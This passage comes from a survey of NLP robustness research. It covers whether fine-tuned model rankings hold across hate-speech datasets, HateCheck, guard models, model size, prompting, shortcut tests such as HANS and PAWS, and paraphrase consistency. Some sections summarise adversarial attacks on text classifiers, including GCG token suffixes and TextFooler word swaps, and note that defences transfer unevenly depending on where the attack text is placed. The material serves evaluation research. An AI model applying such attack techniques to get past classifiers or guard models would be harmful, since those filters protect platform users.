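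The training data mattered at least as much as the pretrained model. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected a new test set of tweets from International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022. The table gives macro F1 on that set. The sample in the middle column is the same size as the single dataset to its left, about 1,100 to 5,300 tweets.

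| Pretrained model | Best single dataset | Sample of all datasets | All 58,213 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLMs | 59.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| BERTweet | 58.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| BERT | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |

RoBERTa beat TimeLMs by almost eight points when both were fine-tuned on the small mixed sample, but lost by more than seven when they were fine-tuned on all the data. Oddly, every model did worse with the full collection than with a small sample of it, possibly because the large datasets dominated the training. Which of the two pretrained models does better on new tweets therefore depends on the data used for fine-tuning.

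No single dataset is the best choice for training either. BERTweet did best when trained on a dataset of general hate speech, while BERT did best when trained on tweets about the 2020 US election. Yin and Zubiaga also found earlier studies too inconsistent to say which datasets produce classifiers that generalize.

Averaging over many test sets does not avoid the problem. When the models are trained on all the data, TimeLMs has the highest average over the 12 original test sets, 70.7 to BERTweet's 70.1, but BERTweet scores higher on eight of them. TimeLMs leads only because it is ten points ahead on the East Asian prejudice set.

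### Hateful sentences and harmless lookalikes

HateCheck uses 3,728 short test cases, mostly generated from templates, instead of collected comments. Its makers chose what to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, hate phrased as a question and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

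On 16 of the 18 hateful tests, the four detectors rank in the same order, with Perspective first, then the first BERT model, the second BERT model and SiftNinja. This order holds on all five spelling tests and on the tests that phrase hate as a question or an opinion. However, the detectors' scores are far apart, which makes a stable order likely. The results below combine the published scores, weighted by the number of cases.

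| Detector | Hateful cases | Harmless cases | All cases (69% hateful) | If 8% were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 89.5 | 48.2 | 76.6 | 51.5 |
| First BERT model | 75.5 | 36.0 | 63.2 | 39.2 |
| Second BERT model | 65.5 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 49.9 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 86.6 | 33.2 | 80.4 |

Five of the six pairs of detectors reverse order when ranked by accuracy on harmless cases instead of hateful ones (Kendall's tau is −0.67). One of those reversals, between Perspective and the second BERT model, depends on a gap of 0.3 points. SiftNinja has the lowest overall accuracy on HateCheck, but it would have the highest by almost 30 points if the share of hateful cases matched the share of toxic comments in Civil Comments. Comparisons of overall accuracy should therefore fix that share first, or else compare the detectors separately on each kind of case.

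SiftNinja scored high on harmless cases overall, but it scored lowest of the four on harmless words that look like slurs (33.3%) and on slurs that a group has reclaimed (18.5%). Its average on harmless text would therefore be a poor guide for a platform whose users often reclaim slurs.

Accuracy also depends on which group is under attack. *HateCheck* inserts the names of seven protected groups into the same template sentences, and both BERT models misclassified more content about some groups, such as women, than about others. In collected comments, the proportion of hate would also differ between groups, so *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022), which uses such comments, first resampled its data so that 30% of the examples for every group were hateful.

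### Guard models

Companies now also use guard models, which filter users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* (2024) compares such a model with others on Civil Comments and on comments from Wikipedia. The two sets come from different sites, but their lists of toxic categories are nearly the same. If the models ranked in the same order on both, that would still be weak evidence of how they rank on tweets without obvious keywords or on comments with deliberate typos.

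The scoring rule in that comparison could also affect the ranking. If a prompted model gives no usable label after five attempts, the comment counts as inappropriate. A model that often ignores the required answer format therefore loses accuracy on a test set where most comments are harmless, but on AdvCivil, where four in five comments are toxic, the same failures would usually count as correct.

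Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, note that many studies still train on a single platform or language, which does not guarantee that a detector will work elsewhere. To test whether detectors rank the same across platforms, a study would need several platforms, a single definition of toxicity, and the same share of toxic comments in each test set. None of the comparisons above meets all three conditions.

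## Controlled experiments on model size, pretraining data and fine-tuning method

Two models in a survey usually differ in several ways. RoBERTa-base has about a third as many parameters as BERT-large, but it was pretrained on ten times as much text. If RoBERTa-base does better on tweets, we can't tell from the two scores whether the extra text made up for the smaller size or size doesn't matter at all.

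Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most comparisons of the two methods use a much larger model for in-context learning, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), than for fine-tuning, such as RoBERTa-large (350 million). They tested both methods with the same 16 examples on the same seven OPT models, all pretrained on the same data. On natural language inference, fine-tuning did about as well on HANS as in-context learning, and often better. Some of the robustness that earlier studies credited to in-context learning may therefore have come from model size.

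A controlled experiment changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. The change can raise a model's ID and OOD scores together along the usual line relating them, or it can move the model off that line, which changes its effective robustness. These two effects change model rankings in different ways.

### Comparing models at equal in-distribution accuracy

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, varied model size, the amount of pretraining text, and the use of prompts in fine-tuning. They used 14 datasets from three tasks. For natural language inference, they trained on MNLI or SNLI and tested on the other and on MedNLI, a clinical dataset. For sentiment, they used IMDb, SST-2 and Amazon reviews of films and television. For question answering, they trained on SQuAD or NaturalQuestions and tested on the other, TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions)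 and the four SquadShifts sets. They also tested the inference models on HANS.

Comparing effective robustness requires models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is hard to arrange directly. Each model was therefore trained many times on subsets of different sizes, producing a curve of ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model needs 100,000 MNLI training pairs to reach 80% accuracy on MNLI and a large one needs 10,000. Their SNLI scores are then compared at that 80%. If the large model's nearest runs scored 78% and 82% on MNLI, and 66% and 70% on SNLI, interpolation gives it 68% on SNLI.

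The large model in this example is more sample-efficient, since it needs less training data to reach the same accuracy. It has also had less chance to learn patterns that hold only in MNLI, so one might expect it to do better on SNLI. Liu and colleagues asked how often this holds.

To test the effect of size, they used five versions of BERT with two to 24 layers. For pretraining data, they used RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For prompting, they fine-tuned BERT-base with either a new output layer or a template. They tuned the training settings separately for every model and subset. The table shows each factor's effect on average OOD score at equal ID accuracy.

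| Change | Sentiment | Inference | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| More pretraining text for RoBERTa | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning of BERT-base | Higher up to about 130 training examples, then the same | Higher up to about 1,000 training examples, then the same | Not tested |

Larger models and more pretraining text improved sample efficiency in all three tasks, even where robustness did not change. So a model can need far less data to learn a task and still be no more robust than a weaker model with the same in-distribution score.

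Zero-shot models are the extreme case because they see no labelled examples. If exposure to ID examples harmed robustness, these models should lie above the line for prompt-based fine-tuning, but they lay on or below it. The result depends on the test, however. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) found in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* that prompted models rely on word overlap much less before fine-tuning than after it, even when the fine-tuning uses few examples.

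The experiment used small models and little pretraining text by current standards. The largest BERT has 340 million parameters, and 1 billion tokens is a small fraction of the 160 gigabytes of text used to pretrain the released RoBERTa. The finding that pretraining text made little difference in question answering might not hold at that scale.

### Where single test sets depart from the average

Results on individual test sets sometimes contradict the table. For example, prompts raise average robustness in natural language inference when training data is scarce, but they do not make models trained on MNLI more robust on SNLI. Two other exceptions are larger than this one.

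Larger models are more robust in sentiment analysis on average, but they are less robust when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute this to text length, because IMDb reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences and size doesn't help a model handle longer text than it trained on. A larger BERT is more accurate on SST-2 but no more accurate on IMDb, so its IMDb accuracy falls further below the level predicted from its SST-2 accuracy. In Hendrycks and colleagues' suite, BERT-large's lead over BERT-base was also smaller on IMDb than on SST-2.

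This affects rankings as well as averages. On SST-2, models of different sizes rank in a clear order. If size makes no difference on IMDb, small chance differences in training decide the order there, and the IMDb ranking won't match the ranking on any test set where larger models do better.

BioASQ is an exception in the other direction. More pretraining text left average robustness in question answering unchanged, but it raised the BioASQ scores of models trained on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues don't give a cause. A larger body of web text probably contains more biomedical vocabulary, which would help on BioASQ but help little on questions about newspaper articles. If so, two RoBERTa models with equal SQuAD scores could score the same on the New York Times set but differently on BioASQ.

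### Word overlap and rare counterexamples

HANS and PAWS both test whether a model relies on shared words, so one would expect a change that helps on one to help on the other. Tu et al. (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* by fine-tuning each model on MNLI for HANS and separately on Quora question pairs for PAWS. The scores below are averages of five runs.

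| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | Quora pairs (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, every increase in model size or pretraining text raised the score, and the models ranked in the same order as on MNLI. On PAWS, the model without pretraining came second. Kendall's tau between the HANS and PAWS scores is zero. The PAWS order is mostly noise, because the scores are close together and come from only 677 pairs, and RoBERTa-large varied a lot between runs. Even so, the gains on HANS did not transfer, since models that differed greatly on HANS scored almost the same on PAWS.

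Tu and colleagues trace the difference to a small number of training examples that contradict the overlap shortcut. In 727 of MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. The Quora data has 247 such counterexamples among 364,000 pairs. Their hypothesis is that pretrained models do well on HANS because they can learn from the 727 MNLI counterexamples.

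To check, the team removed MNLI's non-entailment pairs in order of word overlap, starting with the highest. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models scored near chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. Pretraining therefore let the models learn more from a few examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, rather than teaching them to ignore word overlap in general.

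Models need more counterexamples to learn PAWS than to learn HANS. When the team trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each dataset, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly towards 90%. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average nine words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complicated grammar. A set of 247 counterexamples therefore gives a larger model little to learn from.

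Training on several datasets at once helped most where counterexamples were scarce. It raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS and RoBERTa-base from 42.6% to 51.7%. On HANS it raised BERT-base from 62.5% to 68.2% but made no clear difference to RoBERTa-base. With this training, BERT-base beats ordinary RoBERTa-base on PAWS but not on HANS. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data lowered the PAWS score of BERT-base trained this way to 38.2%, so most of the gain came from learning more from those few pairs.

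### Size helps on HANS only past a threshold

The trend is less smooth across a wider range of model sizes. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned ten models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They ran each experiment twice, once with Hugging Face's standard training code and once with their own.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, own code | HANS, standard code | HANS, own code |
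|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 67.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11 | 76.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29 | 78.4 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 84.2 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.5 | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

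BERT-medium has ten times as many parameters as BERT-tiny and scores over 12 points higher on MNLI, yet all four models from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium stay within about two points of chance on HANS. Accuracy on HANS begins to improve with BERT-base. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the improvement, since ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in every layer, has fewer parameters than BERT-small but scores far higher on HANS.

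The training code mattered almost as much as size. BERT-base scored 15 points higher on HANS with the team's own code, while its MNLI accuracy hardly changed (83.7% and 84.0%). Bhargava and colleagues rule out architecture differences as the cause and add that doing better on HANS also takes longer fine-tuning. A difference in HANS scores between two teams' models may therefore reflect differences in their training code.

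In the same study, adapters did worse on HANS than full fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 57.2% for BERT-large and from 73.1% to 57.2% for RoBERTa-base, while MNLI accuracy fell by about one point. Each adapter result comes from a single run. In question answering, Awadalla and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between adapters and full fine-tuning, so a method that doesn't reduce accuracy under domain shift can still reduce it on an overlap test.

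In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) found that larger models did much better on the half of HANS where the word-overlap shortcut fails. After six epochs on MNLI, RoBERTa-large got 92.4% of these examples right and RoBERTa-base 76.8%, although their MNLI accuracy differed by only 2.2 points. BERT-large got 68.0% and BERT-base 43.5%, with a 1.3-point difference on MNLI. The gain was much smaller on the corresponding half of PAWS, where RoBERTa-large got 23.9% and RoBERTa-base 21.9%.

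Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning rare patterns even before fine-tuning. They compared how well pretrained models predict the words of 3,000 unseen sentences. The large models did 4% to 8% better than the base models on common kinds of sentence, and 15% to 33% better on improbable ones. This fits the account of Tu and colleagues, because counterexamples to a shortcut are rare by definition.

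The benefit of model size doesn't increase steadily. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT on 16 examples from RTE, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 14 points more on HANS than the smallest model, but the 30-billion-parameter model averaged only nine more. They saw no clear trend with size on PAWS, but this is weak evidence because few of the models fine-tuned on the Quora task had learned it.

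These gains on HANS seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that model size made little difference in natural language inference. One possible reason is that they averaged over several test sets, which can hide a gain on one of them. Another is that they compared models at equal ID accuracy, which requires training the larger model on less data, and so on fewer counterexamples. In the invented example above, a random 10,000 MNLI pairs would contain about 18 of the 727 counterexamples, and 100,000 pairs would contain about 185. A team that trains all its models on the full dataset would see more benefit from size than the equal-accuracy comparison suggests.

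### Prompts and resistance to attack

In the experiments above, prompt-based fine-tuning lost its advantage once training data was plentiful. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, found that it keeps an advantage under adversarial attack. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on full training sets, either with a new output layer or with prompt templates, then ran programs that swap words for near-synonyms or add misspellings until the model makes a mistake.

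The standard and prompted models were almost equally accurate on unaltered SST-2 sentences (93.6% and 93.9%). Under attack by TextFooler, a word-swapping program, accuracy fell to 40.2% for the standard model and 46.9% for the prompted one. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy under the same attack was 28.2% and 42.9%. When the team trained on smaller subsets and compared models with equal accuracy on unaltered text, the prompted ones were still harder to fool.

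Much of the difference comes from the new output layer, which starts with random weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained network to fit them, which may damage what it learned in pretraining. Removing one large random layer from the standard model raised its BoolQ score under TextFooler from 28.2% to 37.4%. A prompted model with one template scored 35.9%, and averaging over four templates raised this to 42.9%. So the template may matter less than avoiding random weights and combining several predictions. The answer words don't matter, since a model trained to answer "jack" or "john" did about as well.

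The prompted models also did better under domain shift. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 1,000 examples from one of five sentiment datasets at a time and tested each model on the other four datasets. The prompted version scored higher in all 20 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues found that prompting gave no advantage on sentiment beyond about 130 training examples, but they used BERT-base. RoBERTa's standard classification head includes a randomly initialized layer that BERT's lacks, which could explain why prompts still help RoBERTa with more training examples.

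Raman and colleagues tested seven ways of training RoBERTa-base, including four defences against attacks. In their published scores, the seven models rank similarly under TextFooler and under misspellings, with a Spearman's rho of 0.89 on SST-2, 0.96 on AG News (news topics) and 1.00 on BoolQ. Accuracy on unaltered text varies by at most half a point on SST-2 and AG News, and by about three points on BoolQ. In these tests, robustness beyond ID accuracy carried over between the two attacks, both of which make small local changes to the text.

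The scores understate how well all these models do, because some attacks change the right answer. Graduate students got 85% of the original BoolQ items right and 74% of the attacked ones.

### Size and resistance to attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, using 20,000 examples per task. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's gradients to choose the ones most likely to change its answer. The team measured how often the attack succeeded on texts that the model had classified correctly before the tokens were added.

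The effect of size depended on the task. On IMDb, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On an artificial task, judging whether the first word of a text is longer than the second, size made no difference to the attack's success rate, although accuracy on unaltered text rose from about 88% to 96%, so a gain in ID accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain under attack. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on IMDb but not in spam detection.

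Training on examples attacked with GCG, which added tokens at the end, made models of every size much harder to fool, but the protection carried over unevenly to other attacks. It carried over about equally for all sizes to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When GCG inserted its tokens shortly before the end, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When it inserted them at the start, no model was reliably protected. Which model looks safer can therefore depend on where an attack places its text, even when the kind of text is the same.

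### Newer and larger models

Recent work on fine-tuned models with billions of parameters comes mostly from neighbouring tasks, and its results are just as mixed. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that, for search models built on Qwen3, attacks on one dataset succeeded 25.1% of the time against the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 11.0% against the 8-billion one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of reward model, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. It found that the middle size was generally the most robust, but that one attack, which inserts sentences, succeeded more often as size increased.

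Size can also affect OOD scores more than ID scores. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, the larger models' advantage nearly disappeared on familiar experiments but largely persisted on unseen ones. Among such models, ID ranking would be a poor predictor of which model is best on new data, and size would be a better one.

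For inference, newer evidence gives little reason to think that size alone stops models from relying on shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 99.5% on the half of HANS where the overlap shortcut works and 43.4% on the half where it fails. Its 71.5% average is below that of the much smaller RoBERTa-large, although the two models were also trained differently. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all nouns from test items and found that, regardless of size, models answering directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The paper attributes the difference to shortcuts in MNLI.

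The benefit of a larger model can also depend on the type of rewording. *FLUKE* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems without fine-tuning it. Increasing the model's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut errors due to spelling changes from 10% to 2%, but errors due to negation only from 22% to 17%. Increasing it to 405 billion did not reduce either kind of error further.

### How size can raise scores without raising effective robustness

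Larger models often do better on new text, but in inference and question answering, size leaves average effective robustness about the same. Both can be true because a larger BERT given the same training data reaches a higher in-distribution (ID) score, and its score on new text rises as the ID score predicts.

Rankings in a pool of mixed sizes then agree because size spreads out the ID scores. With the standard training code, the five BERT models from tiny to large, excluding mini, score between 64% and 86% on MNLI, a standard deviation of 0.24 on the probit scale. Suppose that size has no effect on effective robustness, that two OOD sets follow lines with a slope of 1, and that models scatter around each line independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 (about two points of accuracy). The correlation between the two OOD scores is then the ID variance divided by the total variance, 0.06/0.07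 = 0.86, and about 83% of model pairs keep their order. For models of one size whose ID scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 (about one point), the correlation is 0.2 and 56% of pairs keep their order.

The evidence for this account is good for ordinary changes of source in natural language inference and question answering. Besides the equal-accuracy comparison, Awadalla and colleagues found no strong effect of size on effective robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families. Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that larger BERT models don't have smaller gaps is weaker support, because a gap doesn't account for the usual relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Liu and colleagues give no rank correlations between OOD sets, so the agreement between rankings is inferred from the shared trend.

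The account doesn't fit sentiment analysis, where increasing model size raises average effective robustness. In a pool of models of different sizes, this should make rankings agree even more, since larger models would tend to lie above the line on several test sets at once. The shift from SST-2 to IMDb is the known exception.

Larger models score well above what a steady trend from the smaller ones would predict on HANS, but the models rank in almost the same order there as on MNLI. For the ten models of Bhargava and colleagues, Spearman's rho between MNLI and HANS scores is 0.95 with the team's own code. Only three of the 45 pairs of models change order between the two datasets, and two of those involve small models that score near chance.

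Model size can't be relied on to make results on PAWS or under attack agree with those under other shifts. PAWS scores barely change with size, and in spam detection a much larger model can be easier to fool. A team with one large candidate model and several small ones can expect the large one to do best on most new sources of text, but would have to test separately for attacks and for sentence pairs like those in PAWS.

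## Studies that compare model rankings or shift types directly

Few studies test the same fine-tuned models on new sources of text, on adversarial attacks and on reworded questions. The broadest one covers 19 models, but it mainly examines which tests the best ones still fail, so evidence about rankings has to come from scores published for another purpose.

### Nineteen models and four kinds of test

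In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues collected the pairs of training and test sets used in robustness papers from 2020 to 2022, and kept 101 pairs built on 13 training sets. They fine-tuned 19 models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and averaged three runs of each.

The team tested all 19 models on new sources of text and on challenge sets such as ANLI, HANS and PAWS. The other three kinds of test were narrower. The team used CheckLists, collections of small tests of single skills, only for SQuAD and the Quora question pairs, and automated attacks only for MNLI and AG News. Contrast sets are groups of nearly identical items, most with different answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group correctly. The team ran these on prompted models,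 mainly Flan-T5-11B, whose training had already included data for all but one of the tasks. So no task has scores for the 19 fine-tuned models on all four kinds of test.

On 14 of the pairs with a new source, at least one model scored above 90% in distribution and lost at most three points on the new text. The order of the best models on such easy tests is weak evidence of how they would rank on other tests.

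### Different leaders on different question-answering sets

For each challenge set, Gupta and colleagues report the best score and how far it falls below the same model's in-distribution score. The two numbers add up to the leading model's in-distribution score, which helps show whether two test sets have the same leader. The table gives these sums for question answering and assumes that the team trained all of the leading models on SQuAD, as scores above 91 F1 suggest.

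| Test set | What changes | Best F1 | Leader's F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Source (CNN articles) | 66.6 | 91.5 |
| Quoref | Questions that require tracking who or what a word refers to | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| NaturalQuestions | Source (Google queries) | 66.5 | 92.9 |
| AddSent | A distracting sentence in the passage | 84.1 | 93.8 |
| Paraphrased SQuAD questions | Wording | 92.6 | 94.0 |
| Adversarially paraphrased SQuAD questions | Wording, chosen to mislead | 85.9 | 94.0 |

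At least four models lead on these six sets. The leader on AddSent scored more than two points higher on SQuAD than the leader on NewsQA, but lower on NewsQA. The same model probably leads on both sets of paraphrased questions, and it may also lead on AddSent, since rounding could explain the difference between 93.8 and 94.0.

One possible reason is that AddSent and the paraphrased questions keep SQuAD's own passages, so being good at SQuAD helps more on them than on news articles or Google queries. But the table shows only which model came first on each test set, so the best model on AddSent could have been a close second on NewsQA. Choosing it for NewsQA would then have lowered the score only slightly.

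In natural language inference, the models that score best on each of the three rounds of ANLI and on the lexical-overlap part of HANS all have the same in-distribution score, 92.1%. They may be a single model, although different models could also have the same score.

### Basic skills

A CheckList has three types of test. The first uses simple examples with known answers. The second changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo, and the third changes it in a way that should alter the answer. The CheckList for Quora question pairs has 53 tests.

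All 19 models scored above 89% on the Quora data, but the lowest CheckList score was 51%, from the smallest OPT model. Models with almost equal in-distribution scores can therefore differ greatly in basic skills. On seven of the CheckList tests, no model scored above 60%, so these tests do little to separate good models from bad ones.

CheckList scores generally rise with size within a model family, though a step up in size lowered the score on several individual tests by ten points. The best of the 19 models scored only 50.9% on PAWS, which starts from the same training data. PAWS scores barely changed with size in the experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, so CheckList and PAWS probably rank these models differently.

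### What counts as a successful attack

Li and colleagues distinguish tests that use the same text for every model from attacks that generate new text for each model. An attack therefore compares models on different text, and their ranking depends partly on how the tester counts successes.

An attack is usually counted as successful if it makes the model change a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues also required that the altered text keep its true label and get past a detector. For TextFooler against GPT-2 XL on MNLI, this cut the success rate from 94.9% to 6%. This case is extreme because the team had trained the detector on TextFooler's output. For DeepWordBug, which changes letters instead of words, the stricter count lowered the success rate by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI and 20.3 on AG News.

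For three of the five attacks, GPT-4 judged that the alterations had changed the correct label for about 40% of the altered MNLI pairs. The team estimated that 10% to 20% of GPT-4's judgements were wrong. A model that changes its answer to match the new label is right, but it is usually counted as fooled. A model that follows meaning closely could therefore rank below one that ignores small changes.

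The team attacked 100 examples per dataset. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is too large to rank 19 models reliably.

### The same model with different training data

Candidate models from one team often start from the same pretrained model but differ in their training data. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared five such versions of RoBERTa on natural language inference. The baseline was trained on SNLI. The other four were trained on SNLI plus MNLI, on SNLI plus randomly edited copies of its pairs, with a method that discourages known shortcuts, or on only the 10% of SNLI that was hardest for simple classifiers. This last method, filtering, assumes that easy examples teach shortcuts.

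The team reports an average over ten OOD tests. The table splits that average into the three parts of HANS and the other seven tests, which cover areas such as word knowledge, logic and spelling errors. The last column is average accuracy on SNLI test pairs after six kinds of automatic edit, such as swapping letters or substituting synonyms.

| Training | SNLI (ID) | HANS | Seven other tests | Edited SNLI |
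|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6 | 46.1 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8 | 50.8 | 68.7 | 80.0 |
| SNLI with edited copies | 87.2 | 50.7 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| Shortcuts discouraged | 81.8 | 51.2 | 68.6 | 80.1 |
| Filtered SNLI | 62.6 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 64.3 |

Filtering the training data gave the best OOD average, 65.8% against 61.7% for the baseline, but by far the worst accuracy on edited text, such as sentences with typos. Choosing training data by OOD average would therefore have selected the version that did worst on edited text.

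However, the whole gain comes from HANS. On the other seven tests, all five versions are within 0.3 points of each other. The conflict is therefore between word-overlap tests and edited text, and it doesn't involve a new source of text.

The filtered version scored low on edited text because it was worse at SNLI in general, not because it was especially weak against edits. It trailed the baseline by 27 points on ordinary SNLI pairs and by 15 on edited ones, and accuracy under attack also counts the items a model would have got wrong without the edits. These numbers call for some caution, because the version trained to avoid shortcuts scored 89.2% on one kind of edited text and 81.8% on the original, a gain that the edits can hardly explain.

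If the filtered version is excluded, the other four rank in the same order on the OOD average and on edited text. This agreement is weak evidence, because their scores on edited text differ by less than half a point.

Question answering gave a clearer result. Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT on NaturalQuestions and tested it on edited questions and on six other datasets, most of which take their passages from a different source. Adding five more training sets gave the best results on both tests. It raised average exact match from 32.9% to 42.7% on the six datasets, but only from 59.5% to 61.0% on the edited questions. Filtering the training data gave the worst results, at 21.4% and 47.4%. The five versions of the model ranked almost the same on both tests, with only one of the ten pairs changing order (Kendall's tau of 0.8).

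*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) studied prompted models. It found no relation between adversarial and out-of-distribution accuracy for Llama2-7b, a negative one for Llama2-13b and a positive one for Mixtral-8x7b. Each result is a line fitted to three or four prompting strategies within one model, on two adversarial and two out-of-distribution benchmarks, so one unusual score can reverse the line's slope. Because each line covers a single model, the results don't rank models against each other.

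### Consistency under rewording

Attacks seldom use full paraphrases, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of generating reliably accurate ones, so there is little direct evidence on how fine-tuned models rank under rewording. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) cites a 2019 test in which paraphrasing MNLI pairs lowered accuracy, but only one model was tested. The paper itself studies how a model's accuracy on reasoning problems relates to its consistency, meaning how often it does equally well on different wordings of the same problem.

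A short calculation shows why the two are related. Suppose a model answers a share p of the possible wordings of a problem correctly, where p differs from problem to problem. Its accuracy a is the average of p. Its consistency c is the chance that, for two random wordings of one problem, it gets both right or both wrong:

c = 1 − 2a(1 − a) + 2v,

where v is the variance of p across problems. If the model treats all wordings of a problem alike, v is as large as it can be and c is 1. If it is equally shaky on every problem, v is zero. At 80% accuracy, consistency can therefore lie anywhere from 0.68 to 1, and at 95% accuracy from about 0.91 to 1.

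The minimum consistency rises with accuracy once accuracy passes 50%. When models vary widely in accuracy, ranking them by consistency therefore tends to give a similar order to ranking them by accuracy, much as OOD rankings tend to match the ID ranking. Among models with nearly equal accuracy, v determines the order, and ID accuracy does not predict v.

Ordinary and adversarial rewording can also rank the same models differently, even when every paraphrase is fair. For example, two hypothetical models could both be 80% accurate over all wordings. Model A solves the same four-fifths of the problems under every wording, while Model B has an independent 80% chance of solving each wording of each problem. They tie on randomly chosen paraphrases. If a tester instead tries four paraphrases of each problem and keeps the worst result, A still scores 80%, but B falls to 0.8⁴, or 41%.

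In the SQuAD results above, ordinary paraphrases lowered the leading model's F1 by 1.4 points and adversarial ones lowered it by 8.1. This model apparently led on both, which is mild evidence that the two rankings agree at the top.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure the same skill

Even if model rankings differ between kinds of shift, they could still agree within a kind. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) tested this for compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It used a measure called concurrence, the correlation between the scores of one set of models on two test sets. Because the correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, concurrence measures ranking transfer as defined here, except that each test set comes with its own training data.

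The tasks differ from the four in the earlier sections. Three of the datasets, GeoQuery, Spider and COGS, involve semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression, such as a database query for the average price of flights from Los Angeles. People wrote the sentences in GeoQuery and Spider, while a program generated those in COGS. The fourth, SCAN, was also generated by a program, and its task is to turn commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into sequences of actions.

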